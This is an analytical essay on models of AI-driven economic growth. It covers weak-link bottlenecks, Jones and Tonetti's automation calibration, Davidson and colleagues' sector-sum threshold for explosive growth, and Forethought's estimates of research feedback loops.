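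The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers can achieve much more than a thousand only if they divide the work sensibly, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that moving from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a lot in one step. But copies of one system tend to share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied.

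In a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers could work on their own coordination, since better coordination tools are largely software. To shorten experiments, they would have to find shorter ones that were just as informative or training methods with fewer sequential steps, because physical compute is fixed and they could not build faster chips. Waiting for experiments may therefore be a harder limit to overcome than coordination.

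To measure the ceiling, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The results would show the team size at which additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. The experiment has to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem, because a large team uses up the easy improvements sooner and may slow down even if its members work together perfectly.

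Such a test would be more informative about coordination than about waiting time. Record-setting training runs in the public contest that Cunningham and Shetty studied take less than two minutes, so agents can complete many rounds in a day. A ceiling measured under those conditions could be far too high for research that depends on training runs lasting weeks or months.

### Research judgement as a separate input

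A ceiling on the number of useful researchers doesn't limit how good each researcher is. Trammell lists better research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up progress. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, taste is a separate input from the number of researchers.

This matters most when experiments are scarce. With σ at 0.1, a hundredfold increase in labour raised research effort by only 8 per cent. If those researchers also chose experiments well enough to make each unit of compute as productive as 2.3 units had been, research effort would be about 2.5 times its original level. A model that counted only the number of researchers would miss almost all of this gain.

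The modeller must also decide whether to treat better judgement as more chips or as more time. Jaffe and Sherburn let each system run only one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. They warn that this isn't equivalent to having twice as many chips. With λ at 0.5, doubling parallel effort makes progress 1.4 times as fast, whereas finishing all the work in half the time makes it twice as fast.

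That difference can determine whether percentage growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labour is abundant, compute is fixed, and taste improves in proportion to the level of software S, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. If taste acts like extra chips, the pace of progress is proportional to S^0.7, and percentage growth slows down. If it acts like extra time, the pace is proportional to S^1.2, and percentage growth speeds up until it reaches infinity.

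When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend in taste into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better taste alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive substitution, which assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks reflect research at leading companies. The trend also measures improvement per month, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much taste improves for each improvement in software. If growing compute produced part of the recent improvement in taste, that part would stop once the stock of chips was fixed.

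## Tasks that cannot be automated yet and their limit on growth

In Tadepalli's model of research, unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold when AI can do only half the tasks, because people still have to do the rest. Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat output as a combination of many tasks, and automation as machines taking over one task after another. They build on an observation by the economist William Baumol that activities whose productivity grows slowly take up a rising share of spending. If tasks are complements, growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". (One of the two Joneses is Charles, who devised the research equation.)

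Economists call such a task a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea partly to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber ring brittle. Improving any other part of the shuttle would not have prevented the explosion.

### One perfect technology

Suppose AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, and that these tasks currently account for a share s of all spending. In the CES function, Y^ρ is the sum of one term for these tasks and another for all the rest, and ρ is negative when σ is below 1. In a competitive economy each term's share of the sum equals its share of spending, so the other tasks contribute (1−s) × Y^ρ. When the output of the perfected tasks goes to infinity, their term goes to zero because of the negative exponent. That leaves

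(new Y)^ρ = (1−s) × (old Y)^ρ,

and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / old Y = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so output is multiplied by 1/(1−s). Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so an infinite amount of it would raise output by about 2 per cent. Making half of the economy infinitely productive would double output, and doing the same for 90 per cent would raise it tenfold.

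| Share of spending on the perfected tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this formula to estimate the effect of AI that does all cognitive work. If cognitive work is a third of GDP and σ is 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist reports a later example from Jones in which the share is a half and output rises by 19 per cent, which implies a σ of 0.2. The two estimates are close because the lower σ almost offsets the larger share.

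In both examples, the displaced workers stay idle. As in GATE, the gain is larger if they change jobs. If the cognitive workers in the first example all moved to the remaining human tasks, and did them as well as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19 per cent.

### When automation keeps spreading

Let f be the share of tasks that machines do. If machine output is abundant and all workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks cap output per worker at a level proportional to (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)). The exponent is larger than before because the same number of workers now concentrate on fewer tasks.

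If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks every year, this ceiling rises by x/(1−σ) a year. With x at 2 per cent and σ at 0.5, it rises by 4 per cent a year indefinitely, even though people always do some of the work. Aghion and colleagues found conditions for such a balanced growth path, where every variable grows at its own constant rate. Capital's share of income then stays well below 100 per cent, even when nearly all tasks are automated.

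Other paths of f give very different results. In the invented example below, people initially do 20 per cent of all tasks, and machines take over 0.4 percentage points a year at first in each case. The figures show how far the ceiling has risen when σ is 0.5.

| Path of automation | After 10 years | 25 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down, and people always keep 5% of tasks | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
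| 2% of the remaining tasks every year | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 percentage points every year | 1.6 | 4.0 | 25 | no ceiling |

The elasticity is the same in all three rows of the table. After ten years, the three paths are within about 6 per cent of one another. After fifty years, machines do every task on the third path, while the ceiling on the first path will never rise more than 16-fold.

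### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to find out which path the United States has been on. They used official data for private business as a whole (1950 to 2023), agriculture (1950 to 2021), and computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software (1987 to 2017). Because these data don't record which tasks machines do, they used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises published material, to list about a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

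The next step explains growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from having more labour and capital:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The baseline is people's improvement at their tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. The bracket compares how fast machines and people get better at a given task.

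In private business, TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent. With σ at 0.3, taking 1.7 per cent of tasks away from workers each year should alone have raised the labour figure by 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks. That leaves baseline growth in labour productivity of about −0.1 per cent, so all of TFP growth must have come from better machines. Since capital received 35 per cent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3.2 points in every sector, and 9.5 in computers.

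These are minimum figures because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

Automating a task adds nothing to growth at first, because a firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had improved at their historical pace but never taken over any task they weren't already doing in 1950. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared, because the machines would have improved only at a fixed set of tasks and the weak links would have remained.

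The weakest part of this evidence is the chatbot's estimate of how fast automation proceeded. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the central finding almost disappears. The value of σ matters less, since lowering it to 0.1 gives a gap of 2.2 points and a loss of 57 per cent. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half, so the headline figure has also changed between versions.

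The evidence for complementary tasks is better. Nearly all the usual estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, and they are an upper limit for σ between tasks because they also include firms moving tasks from workers to machines. When σ is below 1, an input that improves quickly tends to receive a falling share of income. Computers fit this pattern. Their share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, although computing power multiplied many times over.

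### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add the research equation to the model. A constant share of output pays for research, which adds to a single stock of ideas. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. As machines get better and wages rise, more tasks become cheaper to do by machine, so output rises and pays for more research. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating the production of goods also automates research at the same pace.

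In Jones and Tonetti's model, a curve ranks tasks by how good machines are at them compared with people, which determines the order in which tasks are automated. They fit the curve to their estimates for 1950 to 2023, then extend it over the 19 per cent of tasks that people still do. The data do not show how the curve ends, so Jones and Tonetti try three endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 per cent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

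In the slower of their two scenarios, machines keep their historical lead over people of 3.6 points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Income also climbs to 13 per cent above its old trend. (The paper dates this to 2060, but its growth rates fit a date nearer 2075.)

In the faster scenario, all machines improve the way computers have. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

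Jones (2026) presented newer runs in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The slow path hardly changed. The fast path, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040, with income about three times its old trend level. Both scenarios begin around 2020, and the fast one starts with growth at more than twice the actual American rate. The real economy had shown no sign of taking off by then, so a similar acceleration that began now would reach the same levels of growth and income later than the scenario does.

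### How fast automation has to be

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research among several sectors in their main model, but they also consider the case where tasks are complements. They find that bottlenecks do not stop explosive growth if the share of tasks that are automated rises fast enough.

The ceiling formula and the research equation together give a threshold for "fast enough". Suppose research effort is a constant share of output, population is constant, and a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas cuts the share of tasks left to people by m per cent. The ceiling on output, and with it research effort, then rises by m/(1−σ) per cent. As in the loop with fully automated research, growth becomes explosive if the return to research r times this figure is above 1, which means

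m > (1−σ)/r.

Tadepalli's condition on capability has the same form. A lower σ raises the required m, by 60 per cent when σ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. But the threshold can still be reached at any σ above zero, as long as the human share can keep shrinking.

Jones and Tonetti use almost the same test. They multiply r, which they set at one third, by the percentage increase in output per person that results from 1 per cent more ideas. This increase comes through better machines, spreading automation and slightly better workers. A product above 1 means explosive growth. The product is 0.95 in their slow scenario and 2.06 in their fast one.

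The slow scenario is close to the threshold. By the paper's approximation, with σ at 0.3, the score reaches 1 when machines take over about 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The estimate for private business is 1.7 per cent, but it relies on a chatbot's judgement of what American firms had automated in the 1950s, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two figures.

Even a score of 0.95 leads to growth of 19 per cent a year in the very long run, and a score of 0.90 would lead to 9 per cent, though with a score of 0.95 the economy approaches its long-run rate extremely slowly. The slow scenario therefore supports a forecast of modest growth over the next few decades much better than any claim about the long-run growth rate.

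The two groups of economists agree that bottlenecks can be overcome. Jones and Tonetti get infinite income in their fast scenario with a σ of 0.3. The two groups use nearly the same equations, and whether the acceleration takes a few years or most of a century depends mainly on the assumed path of the automated share (along with the returns to research in each sector, which Jones and Tonetti merge into one).

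The path of automation can also be a result of the model instead of an assumption. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study an economy in which the data that machines collect help to automate further tasks. Even when automation is eventually complete, the human share of tasks shrinks slowly in the long run, as a power of time. Yet when capital can also accumulate, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate, which could not be predicted from the slow decline in human tasks alone.

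### Objections to calibrating on past machines

Jones and Tonetti estimated their parameters from tractors, assembly robots and spreadsheets. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) considers their approach very reasonable as a study of past growth but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. Coey was writing about their January draft, in which AI raised output by 4 per cent by 2040.

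Coey's most important point is that companies have an incentive to aim their research at the tasks that hold output back. The model instead assumes that a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. As other tasks become cheap, anyone who can automate a weak link stands to earn a great deal. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. If research responds to those returns, m rises when weak links are limiting output, and the historical curve is too pessimistic about the last tasks. The size of that error depends on whether money can solve the problem, which it may not always do. For example, hospitals have had good reasons to save on nursing for decades but have not found machines that can do most of it.

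AI might also change the parameters of the research equation. Coey suggests that it helps scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, and explore possibilities more efficiently, which would raise λ. Coey concedes that the evidence so far is anecdotal. Jones and Tonetti's values of λ = 1 and β = 3 come from studies of human research, and a fairly small change would make the slow scenario explosive. If β fell to 2.5, r would rise from 0.33 to 0.4, and the scenario's score from 0.95 to about 1.14.

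He also proposes adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do any task people do. This addition has a limited effect because the model already lets machines replace people completely within a task. A digital worker that can write code but not rewire a house is equivalent to a better machine for a task that was already next to be automated. Digital workers change the forecast only if they can do the tasks at the far end of the curve, so the forecast still depends on the path of f.

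Coey also suggests changing the model so that AI can make people more productive at the tasks they still do. As the model stands, either a person or a machine does each task, and better machines don't raise people's productivity at the tasks that remain human. In practice, people often use AI to help with their own work. If it helped nurses or electricians work faster, output could grow without any further automation. Human productivity at a given task doubles in about 140 years at the slow scenario's growth rate of 0.5 per cent a year, but it would double in about 23 years at 3 per cent.

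Peter McCluskey goes further on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, and thinks the whole difference comes from how soon machines can do general work. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. His forecast depends on general-purpose robots, which he expects around the end of the decade. He argues that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main limit on robots, since their software can learn about as well as people can.

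McCluskey says that Jones's model would produce his forecast if someone gave it his assumptions, though he doesn't try this. He reports that σ is 0.2 in the newest version of the model. By a rough calculation, he would then have to assume that machines take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year to get growth of 30 per cent a year. That is about twelve times the rate that Jones and Tonetti measured. A single type of robot that could do most physical jobs might automate tasks that quickly, but no past machine has done so.

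His evidence that such robots are near is weaker than his evidence on software. He cites the rapid growth in METR's time horizons, a pattern he claims also holds for physical work, and two demonstrations of dexterous robots. He makes a stronger point about the data behind the slow scenario, which end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, but this is true only for labour. He expects energy to become the constraint after 2030, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. If a robot economy runs short of electricity, the effect on output again depends on how easily other inputs can replace it.

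### The case for extrapolating history

Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. During that time the country adopted electric light, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Many of these inventions automated parts of research as well as production, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Someone who had known in 1970 that computing would become 100 million times cheaper might have forecast explosive growth. Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from falling below 2 per cent, and that AI may be the next such invention.

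New technology has also spread slowly. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to transform the economy. Self-driving cars are still uncommon more than twenty years after they completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. There are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, and they earn more. This is because reading scans is only one of their tasks. In the article on which the talk draws, Jones makes the same point about research, where a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but somebody still has to decide which one to invert.

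These cases are good evidence against forecasts that go straight from a technical advance to economic growth, but weaker evidence about the future path of automation. Each earlier technology could do only a limited range of tasks, so people could move to other work, but the claim about AI is that its range has no such limit. Radiologists kept their jobs because software could do only some of their tasks, so their case is little evidence about software that can do all of them. Steady growth in the past doesn't rule out an acceleration either, because Jones and Tonetti's model produces steady growth shortly before one, when its score is near 1.

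Jones relies less on history than some of his readers do. He describes the business-as-usual view as pessimistic but possible, and expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His main claim is that growth speeds up a great deal only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so large gains in output can arrive decades after the first impressive systems. The most useful new evidence would be an estimate of the share of remaining tasks that firms have automated each year since 2023. A rate that stayed near 1.7 per cent would favour Jones's timing, while a rate of 5 or 10 per cent would mean that the economy had already departed from its historical trend.

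## One research sector or several

Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas for the whole economy and set its return r at one third. Drugs, tractors and chips all draw on this stock and get harder to improve at the same rate. Davidson and colleagues instead divide research into software for AI, the design of AI chips, and everything else. Each field has its own diminishing returns, and progress in one speeds up research in the others. In their baseline, growth becomes explosive once AI performs about 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector.

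### How chips differ from the average idea

Aggregate data can make ideas seem harder to find than they are. Suppose ten scientists improve one product by 2 per cent a year. Later, a hundred scientists work on ten products, ten on each, and every product still improves by 2 per cent a year. In the aggregate, ten times as many scientists produce the same growth rate, so ideas seem ten times harder to find, although no scientist has become less productive.

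To rule this out, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied individual industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply there too. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which they treat as steady growth of 35 per cent a year. They measure research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Keeping up the same pace of improvement took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

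Research still has a far higher return in chips than in the average field. Research effort on chips grew by 6.8 per cent a year and transistor counts by 35 per cent, so the return r was about 5. That is 15 times the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. This difference barely shows in a model with a single research sector, because chip design is a small part of all research and has little effect on the average. The difference matters much more in a forecast of AI, since better chips let the same money run more AI researchers.

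### Two technologies that improve each other

Suppose first that there are only two technologies, software S and chips H, and that each helps research on the other:

growth rate of S = constant × H^a × S^(−β_S)

growth rate of H = constant × S^b × H^(−β_H).

The exponents a and b measure spillovers, meaning how much progress in one field speeds up the other. The two βs measure how fast ideas get harder to find in each field. Growth is explosive if the spillovers outweigh the diminishing returns:

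a × b > β_S × β_H.

For example, let a = 0.5, b = 0.6, β_S = 1 and β_H = 0.2. Chips that are 1 per cent better speed up software research by 0.5 per cent. Diminishing returns cancel this extra speed once software is 0.5 per cent better than it would otherwise have been. That improvement speeds up chip research by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 per cent, and because β_H is only 0.2, chips end up 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 per cent better. This is more than the initial 1 per cent, so growth speeds up. If β_H were 0.4, chips would end up only 0.75 per cent better, and growth would slow down. In both cases, neither technology could accelerate without the other.

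With more technologies, or with technologies that also help research on themselves, multiplying around one loop is no longer enough. A modeller instead writes down how much each technology eventually gains from a 1 per cent improvement in every other. Here is an invented example:

| Eventual gain in | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Chips | 1.2% | 0.5% |

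Now improve software by 1 per cent and chips by 2 per cent. Software gains 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 per cent, and chips gain 1.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 per cent. Both gains are 1.1 times the improvement that caused them. Mathematicians call this factor an eigenvalue of the table. In symbols, if M is the table and v is the list of improvements, then

M × v = μ × v,

and growth is explosive when the largest eigenvalue μ is above 1. Here it is 1.1. Someone who studied software alone would have measured a loop of 0.5 and ruled out an explosion, and would have made the same mistake with chips.

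### Why the test becomes a sum

Although the full model has a large table, the test is simple because every loop passes through the stock of AI workers. This stock rises in proportion to software, to the computation a dollar buys, and to the dollars spent on chips.

Suppose the number of AI workers rises by 1 per cent, and AI does a fraction f of the tasks in a sector. Work done in that sector then rises by f per cent. In software research, with a return of 1, software eventually improves by f per cent. In chip research, with a return of 5, the gain is 5f per cent. In the production of goods and services, output rises by f per cent once machines and buildings have grown in proportion.

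General research has a low return of its own, but better technology raises output, and some of the extra output is invested in machines and buildings, which raise output again. Dividing the return by labour's share of income accounts for the effect of this investment. For example, a return of 0.32 divided by a labour share of 0.6 gives 0.53, the value in the calibrated model. The higher output then pays for more chips.

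Adding up everything that comes back to the stock of AI workers gives the condition that Davidson and colleagues derive:

software share × 1 + hardware share × 5 + general research share × 0.53 + output share > 1,

where each share is the fraction of that sector's tasks that AI performs. Apart from these shares, only the labour share and the returns to research enter the condition. The software and hardware terms make up the technological feedback loop, and the other two make up an economic loop, in which a richer economy buys more computation.

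The model divides research into sectors but still aggregates other quantities. In it, an AI worker is equally useful in every sector, and doubling software adds as many AI workers as doubling chips. The sum has no separate terms for experiments, data or factory capacity.

### Where the automation happens

The table shows each sector's contribution to the sum under several patterns of automation. The last two rows are simple arithmetic from the model's coefficients and do not come from the paper.

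| Tasks that AI performs | Software | Hardware | General research | Output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| All of software research, nothing else | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.33 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 65% in a model with only output and general research | – | – | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

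If AI does an equal share of the work in every sector, chip research contributes two thirds of the push towards explosive growth. Measuring only average automation would therefore miss how much the effect depends on which sectors are automated.

Automating all of software research and nothing else puts the economy exactly at the threshold, where AI progress would continue at a constant percentage rate. A small amount of automation in any other sector would make progress accelerate, and a software return slightly below 1 would make it slow down.

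The last row shows the effect of leaving out software and chips as separate technologies. With only general research and goods production, AI would have to do about 65 per cent of all tasks before growth became explosive, five times the share in the full model. Both versions use the same economy and the same return to general research, so the gap arises entirely because the full model gives software and chips separate returns and lets them add to the supply of AI workers.

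In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in the production of final goods. By the paper's coefficients, the ratio is five. It is close to ten only when hardware research is compared with general research.

Automation also raises growth before the threshold. The column reports that automating 8 per cent of tasks everywhere would double the long-run growth rate, and that about five percentage points more would make growth explosive. Because the effect is so steep, slow growth today is a poor guide to the distance from the threshold, and a small error in measuring automation can change the forecast completely.

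### How soon the singularity comes

The condition determines whether growth becomes explosive. To find out when, Davidson and colleagues simulated the path to what they call a singularity, the date on which growth in the model becomes infinite:

| Tasks that AI performs | Sum | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | 9 |
| All of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

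(The paper's text attaches 16 years to the higher share and 9 to the lower one, but the note to its figure has them the other way round, which is the only order that makes sense.)

The path with full software automation arrives first even though its sum is lower than in the 20 per cent case, probably because software can improve much faster than the rest of the economy. Once AI does all the software research, research effort there can grow as fast as the AI workforce. If AI does only a fifth of the tasks, most of the growth in that workforce has no effect on research effort. The sum describes where the economy is heading, so two economies with the same sum can take very different times to get there.

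Close to the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge, according to the column. The 16 years in the table look short by comparison, given that 15 per cent is less than two percentage points above the threshold. The 16-year figure also depends heavily on how the simulation starts.

It starts on a balanced growth path, which is convenient because any later change in growth must then come from automation. But it requires unrealistic rates of investment. On such a path, the share of output that goes into new capital has to equal

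(capital ÷ output) × (growth rate + depreciation rate).

If capital is worth three years of output and wears out by 5 per cent a year, growth of 3 per cent requires investing 24 per cent of output, a normal figure for a rich country. Growth of 10 per cent would require 45 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent would require 75 per cent. An economy that begins the simulation with fast balanced growth must therefore already be investing a larger share of its output than any real economy does.

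Davidson and colleagues address this in an appendix with a run that starts from slower growth. A slower start delays the singularity but does not change the threshold, because initial growth rates do not appear in the sum. In equations of this kind, halving all the initial growth rates roughly doubles the wait, so a six-year path would become a twelve-year one. The six years are best read as an example of what the equations can produce, and the column calls the calculation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration.

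### What unit substitution does to the threshold

In the baseline, σ between tasks is 1, so the tasks left to humans slow the growth of a sector's work but don't stop it. This is why 13 per cent can be enough. If AI does 15 per cent of tasks in a sector, a thousand times as many AI workers raise the sector's work 2.8-fold, and a million times as many raise it 7.9-fold.

If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on the same 15 per cent of tasks raises the sector's work by at most 38 per cent, even if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The feedback loop then weakens as AI workers become plentiful, which Davidson and colleagues call endogenous dampening. They consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. With these bottlenecks, a fixed share of 13 per cent would not be enough.

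Data on computers allow a rough check of the baseline. When σ is 1, the share of income that goes to an automated task stays the same however cheap the task becomes. If labour's share of income is 60 per cent, about 8 per cent of all income would go to AI that did 13 per cent of workers' tasks, and that share would stay constant. The share of US business income that went to computers was more than half that around 2000 but then fell, as Jones and Tonetti found. Computers did much less to automate research than AI might, so their history cannot rule out an explosion, but it does count against using 13 per cent as a warning level for the real economy.

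The column describes the automation share, the labour share and the returns to research as observable, although Davidson conceded in his 2023 report that the automation share was hard to measure. Two reasonable ways of counting tasks could easily differ by five percentage points, which is the gap between the share that doubles growth and the share that makes it explosive.

### How much depends on Moore's Law

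The result is sensitive to the hardware coefficient of 5, which comes from the history of Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of deciding which research spending to count. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, with the network model's other coefficients unchanged.

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied hardware return | Threshold for equal automation |
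|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.3 | 10% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.1 | 13% |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 | 14% |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 2.6 | 20% |

The bottom row is an extreme case. Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so using the company's growth to measure growth in the industry's research effort exaggerates the increase. Among the more sensible counts, the threshold varies by only a few points.

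Bloom and colleagues note that help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science, would have made research productivity look higher than it was. Their conclusion that productivity fell is safe, because any such bias would have hidden some of the fall. The bias could matter more for the network model, which depends on the return to chip research itself. If part of the 35 per cent came from outside the industry, chip companies' own research earned a return below 5, and automating that research would achieve less.

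The same goes for a slowdown in Moore's Law. Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth and pointed out that any slowing would strengthen their case that ideas are getting harder to find. In the network model, a slowdown lowers the largest coefficient. If the hardware return had fallen to 1, the threshold for equal automation would be 28 per cent, more than twice the baseline.

Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of computation per dollar, which is what an AI company wants from a chip. The spending in the data paid for laboratories, machines and materials as well as researchers' thinking, so AI that could do the thinking would replace only part of the input.

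The scenario with full software automation depends less on chips. Without any automation of hardware research, its sum would fall from 1.33 to 1.08, still above the threshold. It depends much more on the software return, which has to be above about 0.67 to keep the sum over the threshold with 5 per cent automation elsewhere. Published estimates of that return fall on both sides of this figure.

### Forethought's three loops

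Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) splits up AI progress differently, separating chip production from chip design. For each loop, it examines whether progress would accelerate if AI did all the work in it. The note is not independent evidence for the network model, because Davidson works at Forethought and the note draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. Forethought presents it as rough research in which it has less confidence than usual.

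For software, Forethought puts r at about 1 or slightly higher. For chip technology, it starts from the same estimate of about 5 and adjusts it in several steps. If people's thinking accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research, r falls to about 3. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI, which might double the figure to 6. Researchers have already found the easiest improvements, which lowers it to perhaps 4, and expert opinion that chips are approaching physical limits lowers it further. Forethought still expects a value comfortably above 1. The doubling is the weakest step, since it relies on very little data to estimate the value of smarter researchers.

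The chip production loop requires robots that can build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so r is 1 even without other improvements, and any progress in robot technology raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. The result is similar in the network model. If AI and robots did all the work of producing output, the output term alone would equal 1, and any automated research would push the sum above the threshold.

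Forethought's probabilities of acceleration leave out regulation and other human obstacles:

| Loops that AI has fully automated | Probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Of the single loops, production has the highest probability, even though its r is much closer to 1 than chip technology's. The probabilities reflect how sure Forethought is that r exceeds 1, and the argument about robots building robots relies on fewer uncertain estimates than the one about chip design.

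Forethought combines loops by adding their r values, as in the network model's sum. Two loops with an r of 0.6 would each fade out alone but would accelerate together. The combined probabilities are nevertheless lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself would be about 83 per cent, and adding r values could only raise it. Forethought explains that the loops share some risks. If greater intelligence is of little use in research, perhaps because people are already close to limits that thinking cannot remove, all three loops are weaker than expected. Splitting research into more sectors therefore adds less certainty than it would if the loops were independent.

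The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start. Better software can improve systems that are already running, but a better chip design helps only once factories have made the new chips. Expanding chip production requires building factories, which takes years.

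## Estimating the strength of the research loop

No laboratory has automated all of its research, so nobody can yet observe r under full automation. Forecasters infer it from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

### Dividing two growth rates

In the research equation, software grows at the rate g_S = c × E^λ × S^(−β). If effort grows at the rate g_E, the proportional change in g_S each year is

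λ × g_E − β × g_S.

On a balanced growth path g_S is constant, so this expression is zero and

r = λ/β = g_S / g_E.

If efficiency and effort both triple every year, r is 1. The method needs only these two growth rates, without estimates of λ or β, so it is popular where data are scarce.

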